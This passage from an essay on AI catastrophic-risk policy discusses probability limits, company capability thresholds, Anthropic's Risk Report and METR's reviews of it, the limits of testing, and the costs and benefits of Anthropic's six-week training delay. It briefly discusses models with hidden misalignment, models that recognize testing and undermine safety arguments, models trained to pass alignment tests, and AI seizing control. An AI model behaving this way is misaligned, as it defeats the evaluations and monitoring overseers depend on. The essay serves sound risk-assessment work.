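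The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to a probability limit. Companies that sign this voluntary code agree to define risk levels, explain which are acceptable and add a safety margin. They may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Each company chooses its own levels, which must be measurable and refer to what a model can do but don't have to be expressed as probabilities.

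### Company frameworks and outside reviews

Company frameworks generally rely on capability thresholds. A company decides in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous, such as helping a novice to build a biological weapon, and which safeguards a model with those abilities will need. Researchers can test a model's abilities today, whereas they can't observe the probability of a catastrophe. But the company can't tell how much risk a threshold allows unless it also knows how likely the safeguards are to fail.

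Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) tries to fill this gap by arguing that the remaining risk is low. The part on misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, mainly gives probabilities in words instead of numbers. For example, Anthropic calls it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behavior everywhere.

A planner can't calculate an expected loss from "very unlikely" because the phrase could mean 1% or one in 100,000. If extinction costs $82,000 trillion, the expected loss is $820 trillion at the first probability and $820 billion at the second.

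Anthropic supports this claim with four others, two of which conclude only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely" and two that it is "unlikely". Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. But a model that recognized when it was being tested could undermine more than one of them at once, which Anthropic lists as a limitation.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment argument in Anthropic's Risk Report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's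 methods would detect a higher risk.

The chance that a safety argument is wrong matters a great deal for a limit on the probability of catastrophe. Suppose a developer argues that the chance of catastrophe is one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong and the true figure is 10%. The overall chance is then about one in 1,000. Nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake, so making the original argument more precise would hardly change it.

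Testing alone can't settle the question either. To be 95% confident that the chance of failure is below one in 1,000, a tester would need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. Nobody can run that many trials of a new model's release to the world. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to seize control. Good results on alignment tests may mean only that the models learned in training to do well on those tests.

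Outside reviewers also depend on the company for evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers saw much more, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. If so, the redactions are a reasonable precaution, but the public has to take METR's word for the conclusion.

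It can even be unclear whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from models as of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR had earlier found that the same section of Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

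### Paying for safety with time

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*; announcement quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it had at the time, so it delayed the main stage of training by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

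The delay is a form of safety spending, although Anthropic gives up mostly time and possibly sales. In principle, the company acted as a regulator does when applying a limit, by setting a standard first and accepting the delay needed to meet it. It did not publish a comparison of costs and expected losses.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

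The forecasters expect more from waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to develop more capable ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day period. Keeping it in place while AI took over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days, which would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland wants even longer periods, and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement.

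These estimates measure only how much later the danger arrives. Anthropic also meant to use the six weeks to make the model safer, which could matter more. Suppose the delay costs $10 billion. A company that counts only the loss of its own $400 billion value breaks even if the delay cuts the chance of failure by 2.5 percentage points. If failure would cost society $100 trillion, a cut of 0.01 percentage points would justify the same delay.

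Two or three extra days of safety research might provide much of that smaller reduction. If the research lowers a 10% risk by a tenth each year, two and a half days lower it by about 0.007 percentage points. Society would then need only another 0.003 points from better security and alignment, but the company would still need almost the full 2.5 points.
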